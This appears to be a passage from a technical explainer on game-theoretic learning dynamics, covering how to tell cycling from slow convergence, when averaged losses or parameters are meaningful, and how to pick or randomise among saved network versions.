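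In finite games with mixed strategies, the obstacle may be the amount of computation each step requires. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that a learning rule that picks a Nash equilibrium and moves straight toward it always converges, but computing the direction is as hard as finding the equilibrium. They conjecture that if some rule with easily computed steps always converged to a Nash equilibrium, every problem in PPAD would have a polynomial-time algorithm.

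### Telling a cycle from slow convergence

Slow convergence and cycling can look alike over a short run, since both may involve rotation. A first check is to compare the smallest value of ‖ξ‖ in successive windows, each longer than one rotation. These minima fall towards zero if play is converging, but level off above zero if it is cycling.

The next check is to halve the step size. A cycle in the underlying dynamics stays about the same size and takes twice as many steps. In Letcher's zero-sum game, a lap takes roughly 700 steps with α = 0.01 and 1,400 with α = 0.005. A cycle caused by the finite step size shrinks. In the earlier game with losses xy + x⁴/4 and −xy, the same change in α reduces the circle's radius from about 0.115 to 0.082. Fluctuations caused by noisy gradients also shrink with the step size.

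It also helps to look for a fixed point inside the cycle by solving Jδ = −ξ repeatedly, then compute the eigenvalues of J there. If any eigenvalue has a negative real part, running longer will not help. If the point is attracting, a run restarted near it may converge even though the original run could not, as in the second example from Hsieh and colleagues.

### When a cycle or an average is acceptable

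If the players incur their losses throughout the process, as competing firms do, the average loss matters more than the final parameters. By this measure the cycle in Letcher's market is better for both players than the fixed point. In the limit of very small steps, play from every start except the origin enters the square where |x| and |y| are below 1.31. The sum of the losses there is

(x⁶ + y⁶)/6 − (x² + y²)/2,

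which is negative everywhere except at the origin. A quarter turn about the origin swaps the two losses and maps the cycle onto itself, so the players have the same average loss. It must be negative, whereas each player's loss at the origin is zero.

Averaging the parameters instead of the losses would remove this advantage. By the same symmetry, the average position over the cycle is the origin, the one point a reasonable algorithm avoids. Hsieh and colleagues likewise found that averages of the parameters could converge to points that are not fixed points.

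Averaging parameters is sound in a zero-sum game where f is convex in x and concave in y, if neither player could have done much better with one fixed choice throughout. Suppose player 1 could have lowered their average loss by at most ε₁ this way, and player 2 by at most ε₂. Convexity and concavity then give

f(x̄, y) − f(x, ȳ) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂

for all x and y, where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Neither player can therefore gain more than ε₁ + ε₂ by leaving (x̄, ȳ) alone. Without convexity and concavity, this argument fails.

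A designer who needs one finished network can save versions from several points in the cycle and choose between them using a measure from outside the game. If the players can randomise, each can instead pick at random from its own saved versions. To test whether this is close to an equilibrium, the designer can train a new version of each player against the other's frozen collection and see how much that player's average loss falls. A large fall rules out an approximate equilibrium, but a small fall is only weak evidence of an equilibrium, because training may have missed a better response. None of this helps if the system has to behave consistently while it learns. Letcher gives the example of a self-driving car, where oscillating predictions could be fatal.
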